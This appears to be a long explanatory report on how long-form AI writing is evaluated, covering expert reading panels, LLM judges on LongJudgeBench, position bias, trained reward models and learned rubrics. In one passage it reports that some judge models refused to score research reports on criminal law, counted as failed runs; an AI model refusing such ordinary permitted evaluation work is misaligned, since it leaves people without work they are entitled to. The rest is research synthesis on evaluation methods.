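Surge built its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, around slower reading by professionals. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors who work through Surge's platform. Some requests are everyday, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and others are meant to be hard, such as a poem in the style of the 1950s Beats. Judges compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and explain their verdict. They score each response overall and on eight further qualities, including coherence, creativity, truthfulness and whether it met the unstated intent of the request. The first ranking used more than 5,000 comparisons.

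Surge has a commercial interest in concluding that crowd votes aren't good enough, since it supplies the alternative. (Arena sells evaluations to AI developers too.) Surge also picked judges who had scored well on its platform at evaluating writing, so the panel partly reflects Surge's idea of good judgement.

In announcing *Hemingway-bench*, Surge AI criticises Arena's method but doesn't show where the two rankings differ. It does document cases where human judges disagreed with EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard scored by a judge model. One request was for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, then second on EQ-Bench, wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences. A judge called this "excessive to the point of parody" and noted that the story continued until the narrator had a law degree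 and an ex-wife. The human judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's response, while EQ-Bench's judge model preferred Kimi's. In the August 2026 *Hemingway-bench* ranking, Kimi K2 Instruct is 33rd of 35.

That ranking also mostly contradicts the complaint that newer models write worse. Ratings rise from 955 for GPT-5.2 to 980 for GPT-5.4, 1038 for GPT-5.5 and 1061 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Surge uses the usual scale, experts would choose GPT-5.6 Sol over GPT-5.2 about 65% of the time. Claude's ratings rise from 1015 for Opus 4.5 to 1055 for Opus 5, although Opus 4.7 is slightly below 4.6. The ranking is the closest thing to a blind comparison of old and new models, which is what testing the complaint would require. However, it stops before GPT-6.2 Astra, and many of the requests call for something much shorter than a report.

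The top of the table has changed quickly. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 led at launch. Google's Gemini models held all three top places in an earlier ranking on Surge AI's *Leaderboards*. By August, Claude Fable 5 was first with a score of 1118, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075. With that gap, experts would still prefer the Gemini response in about 44% of pairs. The margins of error for places two to nine all overlap, so their order means little without more comparisons.

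### What 35 words leave out

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tested small diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes instead of writing it word by word. Nine people compared openings of only 35 words from twelve models and from real web pages, and chose the more fluent and coherent one in each pair. From 300 comparisons, Franca and Tong calculated ratings on the same kind of scale as Arena's.

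Two of the models, ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594), scored higher than the real web pages (1555). When Nemotron, a large language model, judged full texts of 1,024 tokens instead, the real text scored 2553 and the best model scored 2026. With that gap, Nemotron would pick the real text over the best model's about 95% of the time.

One of ELF-M's texts begins with schools that closed because of fires and soon mentions people who "were injured in the fires and were not arrested". A reader who stopped after 35 words would have stopped just before that phrase. Franca and Tong chose their procedure to keep the raters attentive, but they call it "naturally blind" to coherence over a longer stretch.

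The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the judges changed along with the amount of text, and Nemotron may have preferences that people don't share. Each source appeared in fewer than fifty of the human comparisons, so the two models' lead over real text could be due to chance. A better test would have the same people judge the openings first and the complete texts later. Still, 35 words is under 2% of a 2,000-word report, and nobody can judge from that whether the recommendation follows from the evidence.

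### Choices in a reading study

"Humans preferred it" can therefore describe very different procedures. The four procedures below all hide who wrote the text, at least until the reader has chosen.

| | Who reads | How much | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | Trained writers and lay readers | Passages of 200–450 words | A choice and an explanation |
| Arena | Anyone | As much as the voter likes | One vote |
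| Surge AI | Professional writers | Two model responses | An overall score, eight further scores and an explanation |
| Franca and Tong | Nine raters | The first 35 words | One choice |

Which readers should evaluate a document depends on the document. A novelist can judge whether the street-lamp report is pleasant to read, but probably not whether its estimate of electricity savings is realistic. An engineer could check the estimate but still miss that a councillor would be lost by the second page.

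Having people read whole documents is expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, which required reading at most 9,000 words. At that rate, having three experts judge 150 pairs costs $3,375. If the texts were 5,000-word reports, the same number of judgements would cost at least $37,500 at the same rate per word. Cost is probably a large part of why so many studies use short passages, even when the researchers are interested in books.

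Readers can also give one verdict on the whole text or mark the passages that led to it. Marked passages make a verdict easier to check. When two experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study rejected the same imitation of Annie Ernaux, their explanations showed that both objected to its overexplaining, which their votes alone would not have shown. But some faults only show up across the whole text. Any one of Kimi's metaphors might have been fine by itself, and the judge complained that there were so many. An overall score can reflect this, so it makes sense to collect both scores and marked passages, as Surge does.

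Hiding authorship matters because people judge identical creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they think AI helped, according to University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Removing the label may not be enough, though. Some of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts considered themselves good at spotting AI prose, and a detector easily identified the prompted passages. Part of the 82.7% could therefore reflect dislike of AI rather than of the sentences. Researchers could test this by asking each judge afterwards to guess which passage came from a model, and analyzing separately the judges who guessed wrong.

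### The case for lay readers

Lay readers who disagree with experts aren't necessarily careless or wrong, and they are the audience for most writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their general readers are closer to the people who buy books than the trained writers are. If those readers enjoy a story more, it's not obvious why a creative-writing graduate should overrule them. Marco and colleagues go further and suggest that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

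For practical documents, lay readers' criteria may even be better than experts'. Being easy to follow matters only so much in an imitation of Wallace, but it's close to the main requirement for a council report. Expert readers of literary fiction care about voice and tolerate difficulty, and those preferences would be a poor guide for judging a tender or a safety manual.

The argument is weaker where readers want something they can't easily check, such as a correct savings figure. An expert who checks that figure against the electricity bills is applying a standard the councillor shares. This is true to a lesser degree of fiction, where a reader who missed the vanishing diner booth might have liked the story less after noticing it. Low agreement among lay readers also weakens the argument. If 57% prefer the AI passage but readers agree little about individual texts, a developer who follows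 the average will still disappoint a large minority on almost every text.

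## Can a language model judge a long document?

Judge models are much cheaper than expert readers, but much of the evidence that they agree with people comes from answers of a few hundred tokens. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, LongJudgeBench, to test judges on longer texts. Its documents average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Five of its six datasets come from earlier research, and Chen and colleagues created the sixth, RealDeepResearch.

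| Dataset | Texts | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | Three experts scored coverage, insight, instruction following and readability |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English, with tables and figures | Two annotators scored structure, presentation and bias |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer-science topics | Two doctoral researchers ranked the four surveys on each topic, once for structure and once for content |
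| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | Professional evaluators chose the better one |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked solutions | Annotators marked the final answer right or wrong |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews | Eight graduate students compared their insight |

VerifyBench has little to do with long-form writing, because half of its solutions are shorter than 1,700 tokens and only the final answer counts.

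Chen and colleagues tested eight judges based on seven models, running Qwen3-32B both with and without extended reasoning. They tested each judge with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference text such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both a rubric and a reference. The best of the 32 combinations, Qwen3-Max with references, was 67.4% accurate. The mean accuracy was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%.

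### Why 50% is only a rough chance level

Chen and colleagues describe the mean as only slightly above the 50% of random guessing. That baseline would be right if every task were a choice between two documents with no ties, but in LongJudgeBench the judge also scores documents alone or ranks them in a group, and Chen and colleagues convert those scores and ranks into pairs. If people gave two reports 7.9 and 7.4 on average and the judge gave both an 8, the judge is marked wrong, so a judge that gave every report an 8 would get almost nothing right.

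Failed runs also count as wrong. Some failed because the prompt was too long for the judge's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Others failed because the judge refused to score reports on criminal law.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the content of the surveys with a plain prompt, its accuracy was 28%, but the rank correlation between its verdicts and the experts' was 0.02. An order unrelated to the experts' should get about half the pairs right, so ties or failed runs probably explain the shortfall. With references, its accuracy fell to 17% and the correlation to −0.57, so it tended to rank surveys lower when the experts ranked them higher. Only this second result suggests that it was favoring the wrong qualities.

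Judges' agreement with experts also has a realistic maximum well below 100%. On the Chinese research reports, the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time, and judges with a rubric averaged 70.8% agreement with the mean of three experts' scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a mean is a steadier target than one expert's score, but judges may not have much room for improvement on that dataset.

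### What references and rubrics added

The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight judges on each task, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results.

| Task | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch reports | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
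| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Worked solutions | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that references raised overall accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%. Most of that gain comes from the worked solutions, where the reference contains the correct answer and the judge only has to compare the solution with it. On the other tasks with references, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.1%. A reference is much less useful when a good document could differ from it in almost every sentence.

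Rubrics helped most on the Chinese research reports, perhaps because the experts had also scored those reports on explicit criteria. Rubrics made the judges worse at evaluating medical reviews and the content of surveys, possibly because a criterion such as analytical depth is hard to apply without knowing the field.

Giving a judge both references and a rubric could also lower its accuracy. Qwen3-Max judged the structure of surveys with 82.1% accuracy when it had references and 80.1% when it had a rubric, but 49.6% when it had both. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens without a rubric or references, so some of these prompts may have been too long.

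A more capable model wasn't always a better judge. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.1%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 54.6% without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's average over all four settings from 57.6% to 52.5%.

### Does accuracy fall with length?

Chen and colleagues tested four of the stronger judges with plain prompts, splitting each dataset into four equal groups by length. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on the RealDeepResearch reports, the surveys and the worked solutions. On the Chinese research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts.

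Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. Each survey topic has one survey by people, two by elaborate AI systems and one by a simple AI baseline. The baseline's surveys average about 2,200 tokens, and the others average between 23,000 and 47,000. Pairs are grouped by the average length of their two documents, so most of the shorter pairs probably include a baseline survey. If the baseline's surveys are clearly worse, those pairs are also the easiest to judge. With worked solutions, harder problems probably need longer answers, so difficulty may explain the drop there. A cleaner test would put the same flaw into short and long versions of the same report.

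A strong recent model can apparently handle large amounts of text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results for judges that compared two responses to a long input. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% accuracy at every input length up to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, though the longest group had only nine items. But only the input was long in these comparisons, and a judge can often check a response by finding one passage in the input.

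### A long answer to the wrong question

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a computational chemistry question. The user wanted to simulate an external electric field acting on a single-atom catalyst in the program Gaussian, but wasn't sure how the molecule would be oriented. A field's effect depends on its direction relative to the molecule, so the user mainly needed to know how to choose that direction.

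The response, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed Gaussian's commands for electric fields, another program called VASP, and other general topics at length, but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. In the street-lamp example, this would be like a thorough report on LED technology with three sentences on whether this council should buy any. Qwen3-Max gave the response 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

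The 3.4-point gap may overstate the mistake, because some judges give high marks to nearly everything. Chen and colleagues don't report whether Qwen3-Max scored this response above better ones, which is what matters for a ranking. Still, a developer who saw only the 9.26 would have no reason to suspect that the response barely addressed the question.

In another case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented its recently released Streamable HTTP feature. The 14,000-token response mostly described a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the response 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. More careful reading might have caught the chemistry problem, but catching this error also required knowledge of the subject.

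Some judges miss the same kind of fault in texts of a few paragraphs. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, small judge models had to pick the better of two very short stories, one written for the prompt and the other for a different prompt. They picked the one written for the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. The order-swap test checks for it by having the judge compare A with B and then B with A. If the judge picks the first text both times, it has chosen A once and B once, so its verdict depends on the order. A judge that chose at random each time would contradict itself on half the pairs.

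Using plain prompts, Chen and colleagues measured inconsistency rates from 10.6% to 78.7% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 55.6% on medical reviews. The table shows the creative writing rates for four of the judges.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | Accuracy over both orders | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | about 57% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | about 65% |
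| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | about 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | about 55% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. On an inconsistent pair, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, which comes to 50%. If no runs failed or ended in a tie,

accuracy = 0.5 × i + c × (1 − i),

where i is the share of inconsistent pairs and c is the accuracy on the rest. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.584 = 0.5 × 0.62 + c × 0.38, so c is 0.72.

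Kimi-K2.6 was by far the most consistent of the four, but its verdicts were only a little better than guesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a stable verdict on 38% of the pairs and was right on most of them. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency and disagreement with people both depend on how close the two texts are in quality, so neither reliably shows whether a judge can reproduce a human ranking.

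The order of two summaries may affect a judge's verdict because one of them is closer to the source article in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of science articles from *The Guardian*, each limited to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to choose a winner, they gave contradictory verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

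Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. Letting the judge answer "Equal" and consider each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between its verdicts when the texts were swapped by 44% to 65%. This fits their explanation, although the pairs that received contradictory verdicts were hardly more alike in wording than the others.

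Newer judges do much better on ordinary questions and answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) counted how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after sending the same prompt again. The excess was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had three judges compare long research reports on particular criteria. When the reports switched order, GPT-5.5 reversed its choice in 6.3% of comparisons and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.3%.

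Test results for one kind of text may not hold for another, however. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on summaries, yet the model contradicted itself on 62% of Chen and colleagues' pairs of creative texts. Running every comparison in both orders, as Chen and colleagues did, stops either text from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't produce a verdict on the pairs where the judge contradicts itself.

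### Picking out poor texts

A developer may care more about whether a report is too poor to send out than about which of two reports is better. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested panels of judge models on identifying poor outputs. The task was difficult for both the models and crowdworkers, although the models did better overall. Panels of cheap models agreed less with developers' own verdicts than panels of frontier models did. Earlier research on short factual answers had not found that difference, so using cheap judges may reduce agreement more on longer texts.

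Poor texts are also becoming rarer, which makes them harder to isolate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 council reports are unusable, and a judge catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. That adds 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the 65 flagged reports are unusable. A judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would miss all 20 unusable reports.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested something similar by making an improved and a damaged version of each of 40 research reports, and people confirmed that the changes had the intended effect. The team's own method, which scores reports singly and in pairs, recognised 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 damaged versions. None of the three other methods they tried recognised more than 20. If this holds more widely, a developer could see most real improvements in the scores but miss about half of the changes that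 made reports worse.

### Do judges share the writers' taste?

The training that makes models' stories more predictable might also make those models rate predictable stories higher when they act as judges. If so, a benchmark that uses them as judges would favour flat prose, and a model that learned to write more originally could lose points. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests this idea with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

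A "surprise score" measures how predictable a story is. A model assigns a probability to each token in the story, given the tokens before it. The score is the average of −log(probability), so a lower score means a more predictable story. After training, OLMo-2's stories scored 7% to 9% lower and Zephyr's about 24% to 25% lower.

Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. A formula related its choices to the differences between the stories:

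p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length),

where p is the probability that the judge picks a given story. A judge that likes predictable stories has a negative b. If training strengthened that taste, b would become more negative.

Training hardly changed how much weight OLMo-2 gave to surprise when asked which story was better. That weight, b, went from −0.057 before training to −0.069 at the end. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so the change moved the judge's choice by about 0.012 × 0.40 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Zephyr's b rose from +0.024 to +0.076. The experiment used only ten story prompts, so the effect could be somewhat larger, up to about 3 percentage points on an average pair and 5 on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

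The result isn't conclusive, because the stories in each pair came from different stages of training. A growing dislike of something else in the later stories could have hidden a growing taste for predictable prose. The two researchers tried to have a single model write pairs that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories too often stopped making sense. When the researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge with the same preference wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

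Training had a much clearer effect on how the judges applied the word "creative". Before training, both models could distinguish a story from a copy with its words in random order when asked which was more creative. None of the trained judges could do this reliably, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, every judge picked the intact story at least 88% of the time. Changing one word in a judge's instructions can therefore affect its choices more than the bias the study was designed to detect.

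Other research suggests that model judges are bad at recognising originality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.01 between human and model ratings of how surprising human-written stories were.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* used stories of at most 220 tokens and models with only 7 billion parameters. A frontier model judging a 10,000-word report could behave quite differently. The judges also never read stories from their own model family, so the experiment didn't test whether a model favours its own writing.

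### Results with newer judges

Most of the judge models in LongJudgeBench are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also has a successor. Chen and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini models as judges.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5.5. It compared pairs of research reports on the same question and matched the human verdict on 67 of 80 pairs, or 84%. Their own method, which uses the same model, matched 69. It got all seven pairs that people had called a tie wrong, so it was right on 69 of the 73 pairs that had a winner.

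These pairs may have been easier than Chen and colleagues' because the reports came from systems of very different quality and the sample deliberately included pairs with large gaps in score. With only 80 pairs, GPT-5.5's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%, rather than the 84% measured. On the quality of the reports' evidence alone, the method matched people on only 59% of pairs. Measuring how much judges have improved would require running the newer ones on LongJudgeBench's own documents.

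Two smaller comparisons with experts are also encouraging. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' scores, about the same as the 0.57 between experts. The correlation for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was only 0.43. Ideas are much shorter than reports, but *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested a judge on 72 full reports and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with expert assessments. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, using a detailed rubric.

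Agreement was lower when users judged work on their own data. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models analysed data that users supplied and wrote reports averaging about 3,200 words. Users chose the better analysis without knowing which model had produced it. On a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, acting as judges, each agreed with the user 66% to 67% of the time. Ties weren't allowed, so chance agreement was 50%.

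Some of the disagreement was systematic. Users chose the report with more figures in 70% of cases, while the judges chose it in 57%. Averaging over many pairs can't remove a difference like that, and the judges' rankings of the models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64.

The judges may have been right when they disagreed with users. In 37 pairs, all three judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. They preferred the report they rated more correct in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users preferred it in 41%. In their explanations for one pair, an analysis of survival data, two judges credited their preferred report with not mistaking a non-significant result for proof of no difference. The user had picked the report with the better charts. Nobody outside the three judges checked which reports were more correct, so we can't tell from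 these pairs who was right. But training a judge to match those users more closely could produce one that penalizes mistakes less.

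## Can better rubrics or trained judges match expert taste?

A developer can try to improve a judge model by training it on human verdicts. The judge then learns the taste of whoever gave those verdicts, and two well-known datasets of creative writing record the taste of very different people.

LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, is a collection of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, where Reddit users post stories in response to prompts. The stories average 550 words, so most are too short to count as long-form writing. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes. They paired two stories on the same prompt if the upvotes differed by at least 25% and the newer story had more, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of these pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward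 model trained without the posting-time rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. One trained without the length correction reached 70% but strongly preferred longer stories.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. This reflects the taste of a forum whose users, they note, tend to be male, educated and middle-aged.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset that records the taste of a small panel. Twenty language models wrote the texts. Eleven annotators from a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and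 the scores differed by at least one point. Chen and colleagues took their creative-writing pairs from this dataset.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whose verdicts | Reddit voters | Eleven trained annotators |
| Texts | Stories by people | Texts by models in eight genres |
| General models as judges | Best 73% | Mean 53.9%, best 68.7% |
| Reward models | Best 78% | Mean 58.2%, best 81.8% |

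Average scores on WritingPreferenceBench are not far above chance, partly because Ying and colleagues filtered out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, so a judge can't succeed just by spotting mistakes. The reward models they tested were also at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained on the annotators' verdicts, and one of them, AceMath, is a model for grading mathematics. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, trained theirs on 43,827 pairs from the same forum as their test. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that expert taste is harder to learn than Reddit users' taste.

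The wording of the instructions may also have lowered the general models' scores. Ying and colleagues asked them to judge creativity, style and emotional resonance, and in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* the word "creative" had confused the small trained judges.

### One model's 81.8%

Some reward models output only a number. Others write their verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Ying and colleagues report that reward models that reason "achieve 81.8% accuracy", against 52.7% for those that output a number, and conclude that reasoning explains the difference.

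The 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese ones. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, about the same as the best of the models that output a number (62.6%). *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on these pairs, and 63.2% for its own best judge, which was trained to use rubrics. Different settings might explain some of the 22-point difference. Ying and colleagues' tables also seem to contain errors, since two unrelated reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres. Until someone reproduces the 81.8%, the low sixties are a safer estimate of what reward models achieve on this dataset.

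Other research doesn't show a general advantage for reasoning either. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered their trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on varied preferences, found that models that output a number judged writing better than those that write a verdict. The way judges learn to reason may explain the conflict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a small judge to predict the verdicts of a larger one, which agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time. The small judge was 64.7% accurate when it learned by imitating another model's reasoning, as Fein and colleagues' judge had, and 83.2% accurate when it was rewarded for correct verdicts and could develop its own reasoning.

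Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varies widely by genre, from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-playing for a single model. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only 11 pairs, of which the model judged two correctly. The low accuracy on English scripts is harder to dismiss as chance, because 11 of the 14 general models were right less than 40% of the time on about 23 pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these models probably share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

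### Trained judges on unfamiliar texts

A judge trained on human stories may not work as well on stories by models, which is what a developer needs it for. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers compared the two, choosing the reward model's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The reward model did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance, but its result is weak for a comparison between the two extremes of 64 stories. The stories may have been very similar in quality, or features that predict Reddit votes may matter less in models' prose.

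*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) applied another trained reward model to texts in which people had marked problems. The model's scores correlated at 0.48 with the number of marked passages in news articles, but at only 0.19 in texts from MS MARCO, a collection built around web searches. A reward model trained on one group's taste in one kind of text therefore needs checking again on each new kind.

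### HoWToBench's tree of criteria

Developers can also keep an ordinary judge model and change how it arrives at a score. *HoWToBench* splits the overall score into content, format and impression. Content has four criteria: coherence, logic, richness, and the opening and ending. Format covers structure, paragraphing and formatting. Impression is a single overall mark.

Judge models score each content criterion from 1 to 10, using a rubric and a reference text. Another model reads the brief and decides how much each criterion should count, and the weights in a branch add up to 1. The content score is then

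content = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄,

where each s is a mark and each w its weight. For the street-lamp report, the weights might be 0.3 for coherence, 0.4 for logic, 0.2 for richness and 0.1 for the opening and ending. A report with marks of 8, 4, 6 and 9 would get 2.4 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 6.1. A plain average would give it 6.75, which hides more of the weak logic.

Many model judges choose their own criteria, score each one and combine the scores, all in a single answer. HoWToBench found that such a judge might average the scores in one run and emphasise one of them in the next. Setting the weights separately made the judging more stable.

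To test the method, 36 people with backgrounds in writing scored texts that nine models wrote for 221 briefs. The tree's scores correlated with theirs at 0.93. This correlation uses only the average human score and average tree score for each model, and with just nine pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.98. Plain averaging of the same criteria reached 0.89, and the overlap metric BLEU-1 reached 0.75.

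Nine models form 36 pairs. The tree's Kendall correlation of 0.83 means that it put 33 pairs in the same order as the annotators, while plain averaging, at 0.61, matched them on 29. The four extra pairs gained from the weights are useful to someone choosing a model. They are very little evidence of whether the tree could identify the better of a writer's two drafts, because the study reports no correlation for single texts.

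The same caution applies to *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates systems that write literature reviews and gives the judge examples selected to suit the task. Across five criteria, these examples raised the correlation between GPT-5.4's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking from a range of 0.37–0.77 to 0.83–0.95. Selected examples also helped another judge, Qwen3-235B, more than random ones did.

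HoWToBench also damaged 50 model-written texts on purpose. Each change should lower the score. This includes the change of genre, because the new genre was not the one the brief asked for.

| Change to the text | Tree | Judge that picks its own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three paragraphs or sentences removed | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Up to three paragraphs repeated | −0.49 | −0.30 |
| Turned into a comment | −0.30 | +0.08 |
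| Turned into a letter | −0.31 | +0.04 |
| Turned into an official document | −0.97 | +0.20 |
| Turned into a poem | −0.62 | +0.82 |

The tree's score fell every time. The other judge's score barely changed when text was missing and rose when texts had become poems. The test used only crude damage, though, so it doesn't show whether the tree's score would also fall for a street-lamp report that is complete and in the right genre but gives the wrong savings figure.

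### Why judges preferred models to experts

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by introducing reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), a method that learns the criteria from expert writing. Most of the work took place at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

They first tested ordinary judges. They removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from a computer-science paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each write a replacement of about the same length. Each model then judged which version was better, with the two shown in both orders. The judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

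Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 draft instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section. These rubrics made the problem worse, because with them the model's version scored higher than the expert's every time.

Some of the replacements may have been better, so these results don't prove that the judges were wrong. But the rubrics were flawed, because an early version of the instructions called for the claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey, which turned the rubrics into checklists. A good introduction leaves most results for later, yet a model that includes them all earns points for every item and produces what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper".

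A checklist for the conclusion of the street-lamp report might give one point each for mentioning the number of lamps, the current bill, the survey result, the maintenance costs and the payback period. A human writer who has already covered all five might end with just the payback period and a clear recommendation, and score one out of five. A model that repeats everything would score five, although the councillor would have to read the same figures twice.

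### How the rubrics are relearned

Li and colleagues then changed the instructions until the rubrics favoured the experts. One round works as follows.

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and follows the instructions to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge model scores the expert's section and a model's section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program calculates the weighted average and lowers it if the section is too long or too short.
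3. The program subtracts the model's score from the expert's. A negative gap means that the rubric favours the model.
4. Another model, Kimi K2.6, gets the instructions, the average scores and a list of examples with the worst gaps first, including the judge's short explanations. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.

Kimi is never shown the sections themselves, and a length limit stops it from simply adding more requirements. The prompt also tells it to widen the gap based on real quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship.

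Li and colleagues ran seven rounds of rubric learning on 32 sections from eight papers and checked the results on 20 sections from five others. There, the experts' average score minus the model's started at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. (The final averages differ by 2.3, so they probably don't come from the peak round.) About three-quarters of the change came from the model's lower scores, and the experts still received only half marks from rubrics learned in their favour.

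The learned instructions give the most weight to staying within the section's purpose, and they include the principle "Omission Is a Virtue". This corrects the checklist problem, but some of the rules are too strict, and a rule that suits eight papers can easily be wrong for another. For example, one forbids exact numerical results in an abstract, and a single violation should limit the score for that criterion to 5 out of 10. Yet the abstracts of both LitBench and HoWToBench give exact results, and many readers would want them to.

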